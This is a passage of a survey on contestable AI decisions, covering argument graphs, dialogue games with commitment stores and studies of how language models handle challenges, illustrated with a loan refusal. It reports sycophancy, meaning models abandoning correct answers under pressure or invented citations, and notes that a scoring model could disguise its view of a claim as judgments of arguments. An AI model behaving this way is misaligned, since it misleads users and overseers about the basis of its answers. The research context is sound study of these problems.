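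However, the training rewards scores that lead to the right verdict, and the scoring model sees the claim along with each argument. The model could therefore learn to recognize claims that are probably true and give a high score to any argument that supports them. Its scores would then look like judgments of the arguments but reflect its opinion of the claim. The training can also penalize the model for scoring paraphrases of an argument differently, which makes the scores more consistent but doesn't prevent the model from doing this.

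### What a challenge is guaranteed to change

A user who disputes a chatbot's answer can't be sure how her objection will affect the next one. In an argument graph, the formula that computes the verdict can guarantee at least the direction in which an objection moves it. Freedman and colleagues define two such guarantees for graphs in which each argument has a single path to the claim. An argument is on the claim's side if that path contains an even number of attacks, so an argument that attacks one of the claim's attackers counts in the claim's favor.

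- **Base score contestability:** raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the score of an argument on the other side never increases it.
- **Argument relation contestability:** adding an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and adding one on the other side never increases it.

They prove that DF-QuAD satisfies both. The applicant can therefore add her argument about parental leave knowing that it won't hurt her.

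It might not help her either, because "never lowers" includes staying the same. A formula that left "Grant the loan" at 0.5 whatever anyone argued would satisfy both properties. Arguments can change the strength DF-QuAD calculates, but a good argument can also leave it unchanged. Suppose the bank has two attackers with strengths of 1, "Her employment was not continuous" and "She missed payments last year", and the income argument still scores 0.6. The combined attack is 1, and the strength of "Grant the loan" is 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.3.

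The applicant then proves that the missed payments belonged to someone else. Her argument scores 1 and reduces that attacker's strength to 0. But the other attacker still has a strength of 1, so the combined attack remains 1 and "Grant the loan" stays at 0.3. This would make sense if either objection were conclusive by itself. But a language model may give a score of 1 to an argument that is far from conclusive, and then rebutting the other objection doesn't change the loan's score.

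Stronger versions of the two properties require any such change to alter the claim's strength, unless that strength is already 1. DF-QuAD fails them, as the example shows. With quadratic energy, the applicant's proof would have raised "Grant the loan" from 0.17 to 0.28. Even the strong properties guarantee only some effect, and here the bank would still refuse her, though her claim would be closer to approval.

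Freedman and colleagues state that quadratic energy satisfies the strong versions, but there are exceptions. Suppose an attacking argument has a base score of 1 and a supporter that scores 0.8. If the applicant adds an argument against it that scores 0.5, the support still outweighs her argument, so the attacking argument stays at 1, the maximum score. Keeping base scores strictly between 0 and 1 would avoid this.

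Changes meant to improve the scores can also break the weak guarantee. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *ART* that a model scoring arguments one at a time may not use its scale consistently. In their method, a judge model compares every supporter with every attacker and chooses the more persuasive of the two. The Bradley–Terry statistical model converts the wins into shares that add up to 1, and the system averages each argument's share with its original score. It then calculates the verdict with a formula like DF-QuAD.

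With Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested, ART was more accurate than argumentative language models on all three datasets but less accurate than chain of thought. With the four smaller models, ART beat chain of thought in 8 of 12 comparisons when the 70B model judged the arguments, but in only 4 of 12 when each small model judged its own arguments. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from a better judge.

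Because the shares have to add up to 1, a good new argument can reduce an old one's share and slightly weaken the case they both support. Suppose "Grant the loan" starts at 0.5 and has one supporter and one attacker, both scored 0.8. The supporter wins their comparison, so its share is 1 and the attacker's is 0. Averaging each score with its share gives the supporter 0.9 and the attacker 0.4, and the strength of "Grant the loan" is 0.75. The applicant then adds her savings as a second supporter, which also scores 0.8 and beats the attacker. The two supporters get shares of 0.5 each and fall to 0.65. Together they count as about 0.88, less than the first supporter did alone, so "Grant the loan" drops to 0.74, which is still enough for her to get the loan.

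### Contesting a verdict or setting it

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website that lets people change an argument graph. A user enters a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and sees the arguments, each with a confidence slider. She can move the sliders, add arguments or upload documents for the model to draw on, and the program recalculates the verdict.

If a bank gave our applicant the same controls, she could drag "Her employment was not continuous" from 0.7 to 0.35 without mentioning parental leave and get a strength of 0.625, the same as if she had made her argument. Freedman and colleagues illustrate contestation with a true claim that their system had labeled false. A user lowers the attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5 because its reasoning is fallacious, and the label changes to true. That user had a valid reason, but the program would have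 made the same change for someone who just didn't like the answer.

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) starts from the verdict the user wants. In its graphs, each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies the strength of the argument at its source. The "contestability problem" is to find weights that give a chosen argument the desired strength. In one example, a film recommendation has a strength of 0.827, but the user thinks it should be 0.3. The paper's algorithm measures how sensitive the strength is to each weight, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats until the strength is close enough to the target.

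Changing the weights cannot produce every strength. If all the links in the original loan graph start with a weight of 1, "Grant the loan" can move only between 0.15, where only the attacker counts, and 0.8, where only the supporter does. The algorithm found a solution for every randomly generated graph in the main test, but Yin and colleagues had chosen targets they knew were possible. For our applicant, the algorithm could reach 0.625 by halving the weight of the attack.

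This makes sense for films, because a viewer who cares less about the acting has a good reason to give it less weight, but a borrower's wish for a loan doesn't justify giving her career break less weight. The sensitivity measure could still help her prepare a challenge by showing her which link affects the result most, and therefore where a good ground for objecting would be most useful.

If contesting a decision means challenging it with grounds, someone who only moves a slider sets the verdict without contesting it. Adding an argument is different because the bank can reply. It might answer the applicant's point about parental leave with evidence that her contract ended during the leave. If that evidence scores 0.8, the score of her argument falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the score of "Grant the loan" drops back to 0.485. Her argument still needs a score, and she can't choose it herself because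 she would always choose 1.

A bank could keep the sliders and still require users to give reasons. When nothing else attacks or supports an argument, lowering its score has the same effect in DF-QuAD as attacking it. Halving the score is equivalent to adding an attacker with a strength of 0.5. The system could therefore turn each reduction into a new attacker and ask the user to write the argument it represents.

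### Correcting the graph for everyone

Argumentative language models build a new graph for each claim, so a correction to one graph doesn't affect the next. The ArgEval system, which Dejl and colleagues presented at a conference in July 2026, builds its graphs once and reuses them. A language model reads policy documents, lists the possible decisions and writes a general graph for each one. Every argument has a condition that specifies which cases it applies to.

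For each case, the language model extracts the relevant facts from a description. A program then removes any argument whose condition isn't met, along with everything attached to it, and DF-QuAD calculates the result. The model no longer writes or scores arguments about individual people, although it can still misread the facts about them.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, using four clinical guidelines. They created 360 patient descriptions by combining ages, sexes, tumor locations, levels of daily functioning, and results of a tumor test. With nine treatments, this gave 3,240 recommendations to check against rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The rules gave each treatment one of three labels for each patient. ArgEval's score had to be at least 0.5 to match "recommended", between 0.25 and 0.75 to match "maybe recommended",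 and at most 0.5 to match "not recommended".

They also tried giving the model an argument scheme, written with an expert, for recommending a treatment. The scheme's critical questions covered reasons not to use the treatment, evidence of its benefit and better alternatives. The figures below show the share of recommendations that matched the labels when every treatment started at 0.5. Graphs with two layers include arguments about other arguments.

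| Model and graph | Without the scheme | With the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, one layer | 69% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-20b, two layers | 85% | 70% |
| Qwen3-30B, one layer | 88% | 86% |
| Qwen3-30B, two layers | 79% | 88% |

The scheme improved two versions and made two worse, so a list of good questions doesn't reliably help a model build a better graph. This may be partly because each version relied on a single set of general graphs, so any mistake in them affected every patient.

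Letting the model choose each treatment's starting score lowered the match rate in all eight comparisons, but it had improved accuracy in most of the tests on claims. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment can deserve a high score in general and still be wrong for a particular patient. A bank would face the same problem if a model gave "Grant the loan" a starting score before considering the applicant.

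To test global contestation, they took the version with an 80% match rate and corrected its recommendations for one older patient with a tumor in the thalamus, deep in the brain. It had ranked surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. For the radiotherapy, they slightly raised the scores of the arguments against it and lowered those of the arguments for it. The surgery graph already contained the right objections, but the model had failed to apply them to tumors in the thalamus. They fixed this by clarifying the descriptions of two facts that the model had to extract.

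The match rate for the full set rose from 80% to 88%, or about 250 more correct recommendations. Asking the same language model directly about every patient and treatment gave roughly the same match rate but required many times more computation.

The size of the improvement depended partly on the test. A third of the descriptions, 120 in all, put the tumor in the thalamus, so one clarification could correct the advice on surgery for many patients. The radiotherapy score for the original patient only had to fall below 0.5 to count as right. Real patients differ in more ways, so a correction based on one would probably help fewer others. The researchers also knew the right answers when they made their changes, and a mistaken correction would have affected just as many patients.

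The two corrections also differ in how well they would carry over to lending. After our applicant's challenge, a bank could reduce "Her employment was not continuous" from 0.7 to 0.35 in its general graph. She would get the loan, but the bank would also become more lenient toward everyone with a career break, whatever the reason. Alternatively, the bank could add a condition that the argument doesn't apply to people whose contracts continued during parental leave. The next applicant in her position would then benefit from the reason she gave, and the bank's treatment of other career breaks wouldn't change.

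## Explanation as a dialogue with rules

An argument graph recalculates a decision when someone adds a reason, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reply to that person. If the applicant asks why parental leave counts as a career break, a bank could add her argument to the graph and leave her question unanswered. Dialogue games address this gap by setting rules for a conversation, including who may speak, what they may say at each point and how the conversation ends.

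The philosopher Charles Hamblin (1970), in *Fallacies*, wrote rules for fair argument so that he could treat fallacies such as begging the question as breaches of them. In one of his games, a player who hears "Why A?" must respond to the challenge, for example by withdrawing A or by supporting it with another statement, B, and the claim that B implies A. Whatever she states or accepts goes into her commitment store, a public record of the statements she has to defend or withdraw. Commitments don't have to match beliefs, so people can hold a bank to what its AI has told them without settling whether the AI believes anything.

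In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Walton and Erik Krabbe studied what happens when a player withdraws a statement. A player often can't withdraw just one, because commitments depend on one another. Suppose a bank has said that everyone who has had a career break is a poor risk, and that the applicant has had one. The bank is then committed to the conclusion that the applicant is a poor risk. If it withdraws that conclusion, it has to withdraw one of the other two statements as well.

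Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, describe a game with ten moves, five for arguing and five for explaining. These are the main ones:

| Move | When a player may make it | What the other player must do |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge a statement | The other player has claimed it or argued for it, and she hasn't accepted it | Argue for it or retract it |
| Argue for a statement | She is committed to it and the other player isn't | No fixed reply |
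| Concede a statement | The other player is committed to it | No fixed reply |
| Retract a statement | She is committed to it | No fixed reply |
| Request an explanation | Both players accept the statement, and she can't explain it herself | Explain it or admit to being unable to |
| Explain a statement | Both players accept it, and only she can explain it | Say whether the explanation makes sense |

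### Explaining and arguing

*A new dialectical theory of explanation* (Walton, 2004) holds that an explanation succeeds when it transfers understanding from one person to another. Both people must already accept the fact being explained. The explainer must know something about it that the other person doesn't, and must have a sense of what that person already understands. For example, a loan officer who tells an applicant that she was refused because of a career break may explain nothing if he doesn't realize that she has never thought of her parental leave as a career break.

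People sometimes think they understand something when they don't, so Walton (2011), in *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, adds an "examination dialogue" to test whether the person receiving the explanation has understood it. The bank might ask the applicant whether it would have lent to someone who took unpaid leave to travel. She could answer every such question correctly and still think the bank was wrong to refuse her. Bex and Walton also let the person who asked for the explanation probe the explainer's earlier replies for inconsistencies, which is far more useful to someone contesting a decision.

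An explanation starts from something both sides accept, while an argument supports something one of them doubts. Bex and Walton point out that the same words can serve as either, depending on the conversation. "We refused your loan because you had a career break" can be an explanation of the refusal or an argument that it was right.

Arguments and explanations also have different faults. Bex and Walton describe a man who tells his bank manager that his friend Jones will vouch for him. When the manager asks whether Jones is trustworthy, the man vouches for Jones. This argument is worthless because it is circular. But a circular explanation can be good if the process it describes is circular. For example, missed payments can lower a borrower's credit score, which raises her interest rate, which makes her more likely to miss payments.

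Users cannot contest a decision through a system that only explains it. Under the rules above, the applicant can request an explanation only of something she accepts, and then she can say only that she understands it or that she doesn't. If she understands the refusal but thinks it is wrong, neither reply lets her say so. Saying that she doesn't understand will get her another explanation. The framework in *Tell me more* (2024) gives users three kinds of follow-up, which complement, replace or validate the original explanation. These could help her find grounds for a challenge, but she would still need a way to make it.

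In *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, Arioua and Croitoru (2015) let the user and the system shift from explaining to arguing. The user can dispute any statement in the system's explanation, and the system then has to defend that statement. The system's earlier commitments carry over into the dispute. Their model also tracks a list of what the user has asked about and doesn't yet understand. The disputed statement comes off the list if the system wins and stays on if it loses. If the dialogue ends after a loss, the explanation counts as a failure.

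The shift has to come straight after the explanation. An applicant who politely says "I understand" before raising her objection has missed her chance, unless the system explains something else. She can't take the words back either, although Arioua and Croitoru acknowledge that people can have an illusion of understanding. A bank that used these rules should drop both restrictions.

### Catching the bank in an inconsistency

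The following dialogue uses Arioua and Croitoru's shift and adds two moves from a game by J. D. Mackenzie, a yes-or-no question and a demand to resolve something. It involves five statements:

- **R:** The bank refused the loan.
- **N:** The applicant wasn't continuously employed.
- **L:** She spent six months on parental leave.
- **A:** Anyone who spends more than a month away from work isn't continuously employed.
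- **S:** Someone who takes three months of sick leave is still continuously employed.

Both sides accept R from the start. The last two columns show their commitment stores after each move.

| Move | Applicant | Bank's system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The applicant asks for an explanation of R | R | R |
| 2. The system explains R by citing N | R | R, N |
| 3. She doubts N, so she shifts to arguing and asks why it is true | R | R, N |
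| 4. The system argues for N from L and A | R | R, N, L, A |
| 5. She concedes L | R, L | R, N, L, A |
| 6. She asks whether S is true | R, L | R, N, L, A |
| 7. The system answers that it is | R, L | R, N, L, A, S |
| 8. She points out that A and S conflict and demands that the system resolve this | R, L | R, N, L, A, S |
| 9. The system retracts A | R, L | R, N, L, S |
| 10. The system has no other argument for N, so it retracts N | R, L | R, L, S |

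The applicant wins this dispute using the bank's own statements, without producing her employer's letter. At move 9, the system could have retracted S instead, but then the bank would be on record as penalizing people for being ill. It could also have replaced A with a narrower rule that exempts sick leave, but she could then have asked why the bank treats illness differently from parental leave.

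Bex and Walton's rules would have stopped the dialogue at move 7, because they forbid players from taking on inconsistent commitments. To enforce that ban, a program would have to detect every conflict in advance. The rules in Walton's 2004 paper are more practical here. Players may take on inconsistent commitments, but they should deal with an inconsistency once the other side points it out.

R is still in both stores at the end, because the bank did refuse the loan. The applicant has defeated the bank's explanation, but in Arioua and Croitoru's system this has no effect on the decision, since users can dispute only the statements that explain it. To contest the refusal itself, she needs the bank to commit to the further statement that it was right to refuse her. The bank would also need a rule requiring it to reconsider the loan if it can no longer defend that statement.

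### When nobody keeps a record

Suppose the applicant is talking to a chatbot that writes each answer from scratch and has no commitment store. When she points out the conflict at move 8, it might reply that sick leave is a special case, or that her income was the real problem. Either could be a fair point, but the chatbot hasn't withdrawn A, so she doesn't know whether the bank will use it against her next application. If she argues about her income, the chatbot can go back to citing her career break.

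A transcript would help her prove that the chatbot had stated A, but she couldn't tell from it whether the bank still stood by A after the chatbot had written "That's a good point." Current language models can take a long conversation into account and may well detect the conflict, but no rule requires them to resolve it. A commitment store also makes it easier to notice when a model retracts a claim under pressure, because the record will show a retraction without a reason.

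The store binds the applicant too. Once she has conceded that she took six months of leave, she can't deny it later unless she openly retracts the concession.

However, a store records only what the system has stated, and those statements may not be faithful to the underlying model. The applicant could still hold the bank to its retraction, but the bank might refuse the application again with a new explanation.

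### How people argue about explanations

Philosophers designed most of these games without studying real conversations. In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) instead labeled the parts of 398 explanation dialogues and built a protocol from the patterns they found. Their sources included journalists' interviews, US Supreme Court transcripts, Reddit question sessions and conversations with chatbots.

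In this protocol, a dialogue can begin with a question, an explanation or an argument. Either side can ask for clarification, and the explainer can add further explanations. The explainee can also start an argument about an explanation, after which both return to explaining. In the transcripts, people often argued about explanations in this way in spoken conversations with each other but hardly ever with chatbots. The chatbots may have been bad at arguing, since the transcripts are from 2019 or earlier.

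Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol with 14 people playing a computer version of Ticket to Ride, a board game about building railways. An assistant predicted each opponent's plans, partly from where the opponent was looking, and players could question its predictions in a chat window. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, players started a new step before finishing the last, such as asking a question and then arguing before getting an answer.

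This is good evidence that people can talk within such rules without learning them. But a researcher secretly wrote the assistant's messages to follow the protocol, which made the conversations more likely to fit it. The players also had little reason to press a point, because they were discussing an opponent's next move rather than a decision about themselves.

The protocol has no rules for commitments because Madumal and colleagues couldn't observe any in their data. In one of their examples, the assistant predicts that the opponent will extend a route from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player replies that the opponent is going to El Paso, and the assistant agrees that he is now looking there. Without commitment rules, the assistant never has to say whether the opponent changed his mind or the first prediction was wrong. A loan applicant would want to know whether the bank had made a mistake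 or had just received new information.

### Games with winners, and systems without them

The Explanation–Question–Response protocol, or EQR, combines explaining and arguing in a single game, so the players don't have to shift between the two. *Explanation–Question–Response dialogue* (Castagna, McBurney and Parsons, 2025) develops it from a sketch in McBurney and Parsons's *Argument Schemes and Dialogue Protocols*. The explainer states an explanation, and the explainee has to question or deny it. They take turns until one of them has no moves left. A player who then concedes the last point and leaves has lost, but one who rejects the point before leaving gets a draw.

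In one example, the explainer says that wind and dark clouds mean it will rain soon. The explainee asks why, given that it is sunny and not very windy. The explainer cites the forecast on Channel 717. The explainee replies that the channel is unreliable, especially about the weather, and wins when the explainer concedes. Neither of them has established whether it is sunny. The explainee's first question counted as an attack even though the explainee never had to support the claim it included.

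This treatment of questions would help a loan applicant, because the bank would have to answer them or lose. Castagna and colleagues also prove that the explainer wins or draws only if its explanation belongs to an "admissible" set of arguments, meaning that the arguments don't attack each other and together answer every attack from outside the set. This guarantee covers only the arguments the players raise, so a bank could win because the applicant didn't think of the right objection.

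Draws are a bigger problem. A bank's system with no arguments left could force a draw by rejecting the applicant's last point and leaving the dialogue, and she still wouldn't have her loan. Castagna and colleagues interpret a draw as a rational disagreement between players with different preferences, but a bank could also use one to avoid conceding. They propose combining EQR with language models and adding it to *EQRbot*, a chatbot that explains medical recommendations to patients. They had not yet tested the protocol with users.

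Antonio Rago, Hengzhi Li and Francesca Toni's 2023 work on argumentative exchanges uses graphs like those in the previous section. A person and a machine each start with a private argument graph that leads them to different verdicts on a claim. They take turns adding arguments to a shared graph, and each recalculates its verdict as it learns from the other. In simulations, the strongest argument wasn't always the best for resolving the disagreement. An applicant who opens with her strongest argument may therefore do worse than one who first works out what the bank has overlooked.

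TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues presented in 2023, lets users ask about a model's predictions in ordinary language. A language model translates each question into a command, and the program runs the right explanation method and reports the result. In a user study, 73% of healthcare workers said they would choose it over a point-and-click system for understanding a model that predicts disease. TalkToModel can show how a prediction would change if an input were different, which might help a user prepare a challenge, but the dialogue has no winners or losers and no procedure for considering a challenge.

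More fluent conversation can even make people less likely to object. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), Gaole He, Nilay Aishwarya and Ujwal Gadiraju compared a conversational assistant with a dashboard of explanations. The assistant improved people's understanding of an AI system and increased their trust in it. But people relied too much on the AI system with both interfaces, and using a language model in the assistant made this worse.

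In 2026, Dejl, Gorur and Toni presented a website for editing argument graphs. It comes closer to keeping a record, since the graph preserves both sides' arguments. But it isn't a full commitment store, because it doesn't show which arguments each side has accepted or require either side to answer the other.

### Are the rules too stiff?

Few people would enjoy contesting a loan refusal by choosing from a list of permitted moves. In 1991, Bench-Capon, Dunne and Leng adapted Mackenzie's game so that people could argue with expert systems. They admitted in *Interacting with Knowledge Based Systems Through Dialogue Games* that the result might be "somewhat stilted". Users also don't always know what to ask. Walton mentions an explanation program, EDGE, with a "what?" button for people who were confused but couldn't say why.

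Users can follow these rules and still write in their own words. Bench-Capon and colleagues' design includes a dialogue manager, a program that translates between the user and the expert system, keeps both commitment stores and rejects illegal moves. A language model could now do the translating, while ordinary software does the rest. The applicant could write, "So if I'd been ill, you'd have given me the money?" and the model would pass this on as the question at move 6.

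But a bad translation could harm the applicant. "Why doesn't my leave count as employment?" might be a challenge or a request for an explanation. Under Bex and Walton's rules, she can request an explanation only of something she accepts. If the model mistook her challenge for a request, the software would treat her as having accepted that her leave doesn't count. Bex and Walton suggest asking people which they meant. A bank could also show her each concession in plain words and record it only when she confirms it.

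With these precautions, the language model largely resolves the objection about stiffness. The rules that matter most for contesting a decision apply to the bank, which must defend or withdraw what the applicant challenges and deal with any inconsistency she finds. She doesn't need to know the names of the moves. The bank can also relax the strict order of turns, the only rule that the five exceptions in the railway game broke.

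Judging whether two statements conflict is harder to automate. A program can check for a conflict if A and S are formulas in logic. But if they are in ordinary language, the bank might reply that sick leave isn't really time away from work, and someone has to decide whether that is a good answer.

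## Deciding whether a challenge succeeds

A contestable system should change its decision when it gets a good reason and keep it when it doesn't.

Suppose the applicant who took parental leave first writes only "I don't think that's right", and then sends her employer's letter. One system reverses its decision after any objection. It grants the loan after her first message, then refuses her again when a loan officer also writes "I don't think that's right". She can win the loan back with the letter, but the officer can undo that with one more complaint. A different system reasonably stands by its refusal after her first message, but repeats it word for word after the letter, even though the letter supports her objection. The letter can't secure her the loan in either system.

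*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) describes two errors a system can make in response to a complaint. In a false reversal, the system abandons correct work because of a mistaken complaint. In a missed correction, it leaves an error in place despite a valid one. A test has to count both errors, because a system could avoid either one entirely by rejecting or accepting every complaint.

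### How often language models give way

Early tests mostly counted how often models changed their answers when challenged. In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged ten models with only "Are you sure?", and the models changed 46% of their answers on average, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced such changes to training that rewarded agreeable answers over correct ones. Researchers call this tendency to agree sycophancy.

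But a model that changes its answer when challenged is sometimes correcting a mistake. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) counted changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong. *PARROT* (2025) summarizes the result as changes in about 58% of cases, mostly from wrong to right. Rebuttals that included citations caused the most changes from right to wrong, which is a risk for a bank whose applicants can invent a source.

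Some newer models reject mistaken challenges much more often. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gives a model a student's correct solution to an engineering problem and a message from the student saying it is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon upheld the solution 98.5% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 80% and GPT-5.6 Luna 76%. The lower figures partly reflect weaker problem-solving ability, since Luna could solve only 64.5% of the problems itself.

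An applicant needs a model that holds firm against mistaken challenges but changes its answer when a challenge is valid. Bui gave five Gemini models 20 reports or calculations each. Fifteen were correct and were followed by a mistaken complaint, while five had a flaw and were followed by a valid correction. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open models by suggesting a wrong answer after a right one, or by supplying a reference note after a wrong one. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged both right and wrong answers with the same words, which offered no evidence: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

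| Models | What the user offered | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Gemini models (Bui) | A mistaken complaint or a valid correction | 55% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Ma and colleagues) | A wrong answer or a reference note | 71% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B (Ma and colleagues) | A wrong answer or a reference note | 17% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B (Lee) | An empty challenge in both cases | 14% | 43% |

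The Gemini average combines very different results from individual models. Gemini 3.5 Flash introduced errors into all 15 of its correct drafts, while 4.0 Argon kept all 15 correct and fixed four of its five flawed ones. All these tests had an answer key, which a loan dispute usually lacks.

### What an empty challenge can do

Lee's models corrected many of their mistakes without any new information, but they corrected fewer when their replies had to be short. Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers when it could write only 96 tokens (short pieces of text), and 43% when it could write 1,024.

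Whether this makes a system more accurate overall depends on how often it was right to begin with. If *a* is the share of answers that were right, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is:

(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time at first, so the challenge raised its accuracy by about 6 percentage points. But a bank's system might change right and wrong answers at the same rates and start with 90 correct decisions out of 100. If everyone challenged their decision, the system would fix about 4 of its 10 mistakes and reverse about 12 of its 90 correct decisions.

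Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show that models can change their answers for different reasons. They replayed conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with and without a line of pushback. On arithmetic problems, pushback made Claude Sonnet 4.6 redo the calculation, and it dropped wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite answer, Haiku dropped right answers more often than wrong ones.

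A bank should want a system that behaves as Sonnet did. An empty complaint can be enough to trigger a review, but only what the review finds should overturn the decision. But rechecking has limits. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges turned correct answers to short factual questions into wrong ones and didn't fix answers that were already wrong, perhaps because a model can't work out a fact it doesn't know. After a bare complaint, a system could recalculate an applicant's debt payments, but it would need the letter to learn that her contract had continued during her leave.

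Pressure is most likely to change the results of borderline applicants. Huang and Zhang found that an opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on moral questions a model answered inconsistently than on those it always answered the same way. The effect also depended on wording. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38 points, while a mild challenge moved it by only 5. Haiku 4.5 moved more for the mild challenge. Two applicants with equally weak grounds could therefore get different results because of how they phrased their complaints.

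A detailed explanation can also make a mistake harder to correct. In a small experiment, Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 wrong answers with or without flawed step-by-step working. When challenged, the model abandoned the wrong answer 29 to 41 percentage points less often if it came with working.

### Can training or prompting separate the two?

Ma and colleagues trained models to keep right answers under pressure, which often made them worse at accepting evidence. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned right answers 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking dataset, but it corrected wrong answers about 50 points less often. Training models both to keep right answers and to correct wrong ones improved both abilities in only 9 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

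The source of the evidence also mattered. Models corrected 7 to 15 percentage points fewer mistakes when a note began with "I think" than when the same note was presented as a reference note. An applicant who describes her employer's letter in a chat window may therefore do worse than one whose bank gives the system the letter itself.

Prompts can have the same trade-off. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 open models that several other models unanimously disagreed with them. With the best published prompt, the models kept 8 percentage points more of their right answers but accepted 15 points fewer valid corrections. Asking models to reason first improved both figures, by 7 and 10 points respectively, but only in subjects where they could reliably derive the answer. The pressure came from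 other models rather than users, so the results are most relevant to an applicant who sends an AI agent to argue for her.

Bui had more success by changing when the model assesses its own work. Before it reads the user's reply, the model writes a private list of its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence in each from 0 to 1. It then follows a rule based on its confidence in the disputed claim and whether the complaint is specific. If its confidence is at least 0.5 and the complaint is vague, the model keeps the claim and asks what is wrong. If the complaint is specific, it checks the claim and changes it only if it finds an error. If its confidence is below 0.5, it fixes what a specific complaint points to and asks for details if the complaint is vague.

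In the loan case, the system might record "employment was not continuous" with a confidence of 0.7, citing a six-month gap in her file. If she replied only "That's wrong", she would be asked what was wrong, whereas submitting the letter would trigger a check.

With this method, the five Gemini models spoiled 12% of their correct drafts instead of 55%, and fixed 23 of the 25 flawed ones, one fewer than without it. When they wrote the list after reading the complaint, they spoiled 45% of the correct drafts. Bui argues that a model that has already read the complaint tends to write a list that agrees with the critic.

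The method did less well elsewhere. When reviewers challenged finished code, it stopped Gemini 3.8 Flash from wrongly reversing itself after mistaken complaints, but the model left its code unchanged after 10 of 26 valid complaints, compared with 4 of 24 without the method. On financial questions followed by a helpful hint, the method lowered the same model's success rate from 74% to 42%, because the model held on to early guesses. The stronger 4.0 Argon's rate fell only from 86% to 84%. Writing down a claim in advance makes it harder to overturn whether or not anyone has checked it, so a bank should want the list to show which claims rest on documents.

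### Who should decide

To judge a challenge, a bank could use the model that made the decision, a fixed calculation, a human reviewer or a stated set of norms. Each would handle the employer's letter differently.

| Adjudicator | What happens to the letter |
|---|---|
| The model itself | It reads the letter and decides whether to change its answer |
| A fixed calculation | Someone scores the letter, and a formula recalculates the decision |
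| A human reviewer | A person reads it, can call the employer, and decides |
| Stated norms | Each side argues about which rule applies and whether the letter satisfies it |

Using the model to decide challenges costs the least, and it can process arguments that nobody anticipated. But the model is then checking its own work, and the applicant can't tell whether her reason or her tone changed the result.

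Tone has no effect on a formula like the ones in argument graphs, unless it affects the scores. If a challenge removes only part of the support for a decision, a formula can also keep the decision when the rest still justifies it, as it kept the refusal after the applicant disproved the missed payments. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found that language models tend to change an answer when it loses one piece of support, even if the rest still justifies it.

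But a formula can't determine whether the letter is genuine or relevant, and a crude one can block every challenge. Bui tried a rule that kept any claim with a confidence of at least 0.75, whatever the user said. For all four models tested, the average of the share of correct work kept and the share of errors fixed dropped to about 50%, the same score as a system that ignored every complaint.

A human reviewer can look beyond the file. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) proposes Australian administrative law, refined over 40 years, as a basis for designing reviews of algorithmic decisions. Under that law, a tribunal conducting a merits review considers the facts again and can replace the decision with its own, while a court conducting a judicial review decides only whether the original decision was lawful. The applicant needs something like a merits review, since a refusal based on an unfair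 but lawful definition could be upheld in a judicial review. But tribunals are slow and expensive, and a bank that automates thousands of decisions may not want to pay for thousands of careful reviews, even where the law requires a human to be available.

### Judging a decision by stated norms

A bank could use a model, a formula or a loan officer to review a loan refusal, and each review might apply a different standard for whether the refusal was right. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer designed their 2021 system, Algocate, around the question of what makes a decision right. They distinguish an explanation, which helps someone understand a decision, from a justification, which aims to convince them that it is a good one. A justification needs a norm, which is a standard independent of the system, and evidence that the norm applies to the case. Algocate, which they tried out on credit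 decisions, uses norms and evidence to set out arguments for and against a decision. "The model gives career breaks a high weight" would not count in the bank's favor, because it only describes the model.

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same distinction with a loan refusal based partly on age. Telling the applicant that her age counted explains the decision but doesn't justify it under anti-discrimination law. The bank would have to show how it followed an acceptable policy, such as requiring borrowers to be adults and loans to end before they retire.

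In their framework, the applicant and a representative of the bank take turns. The representative can start with a bare claim, such as "Your loan should be rejected". The applicant can assert the opposite, which, like asking why, forces the representative to give a reason. Suppose the representative says that the applicant can't have a youth loan because she is over 18. She can reply that she qualifies because she is under 25 and unemployed. The representative might then point out that her identity card gives her age as 26. Arguments based on records like this are usually the strongest, but she can still dispute one if the record is wrong.

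The appeal succeeds if the representative runs out of sufficiently strong arguments, and fails if the applicant does. A bank therefore can't avoid losing by forcing a draw, as it could in some of the dialogue games. The result can create obligations, such as a duty to change the decision. Dignum and colleagues mention a prototype automated arbitrator but report no results from real disputes.

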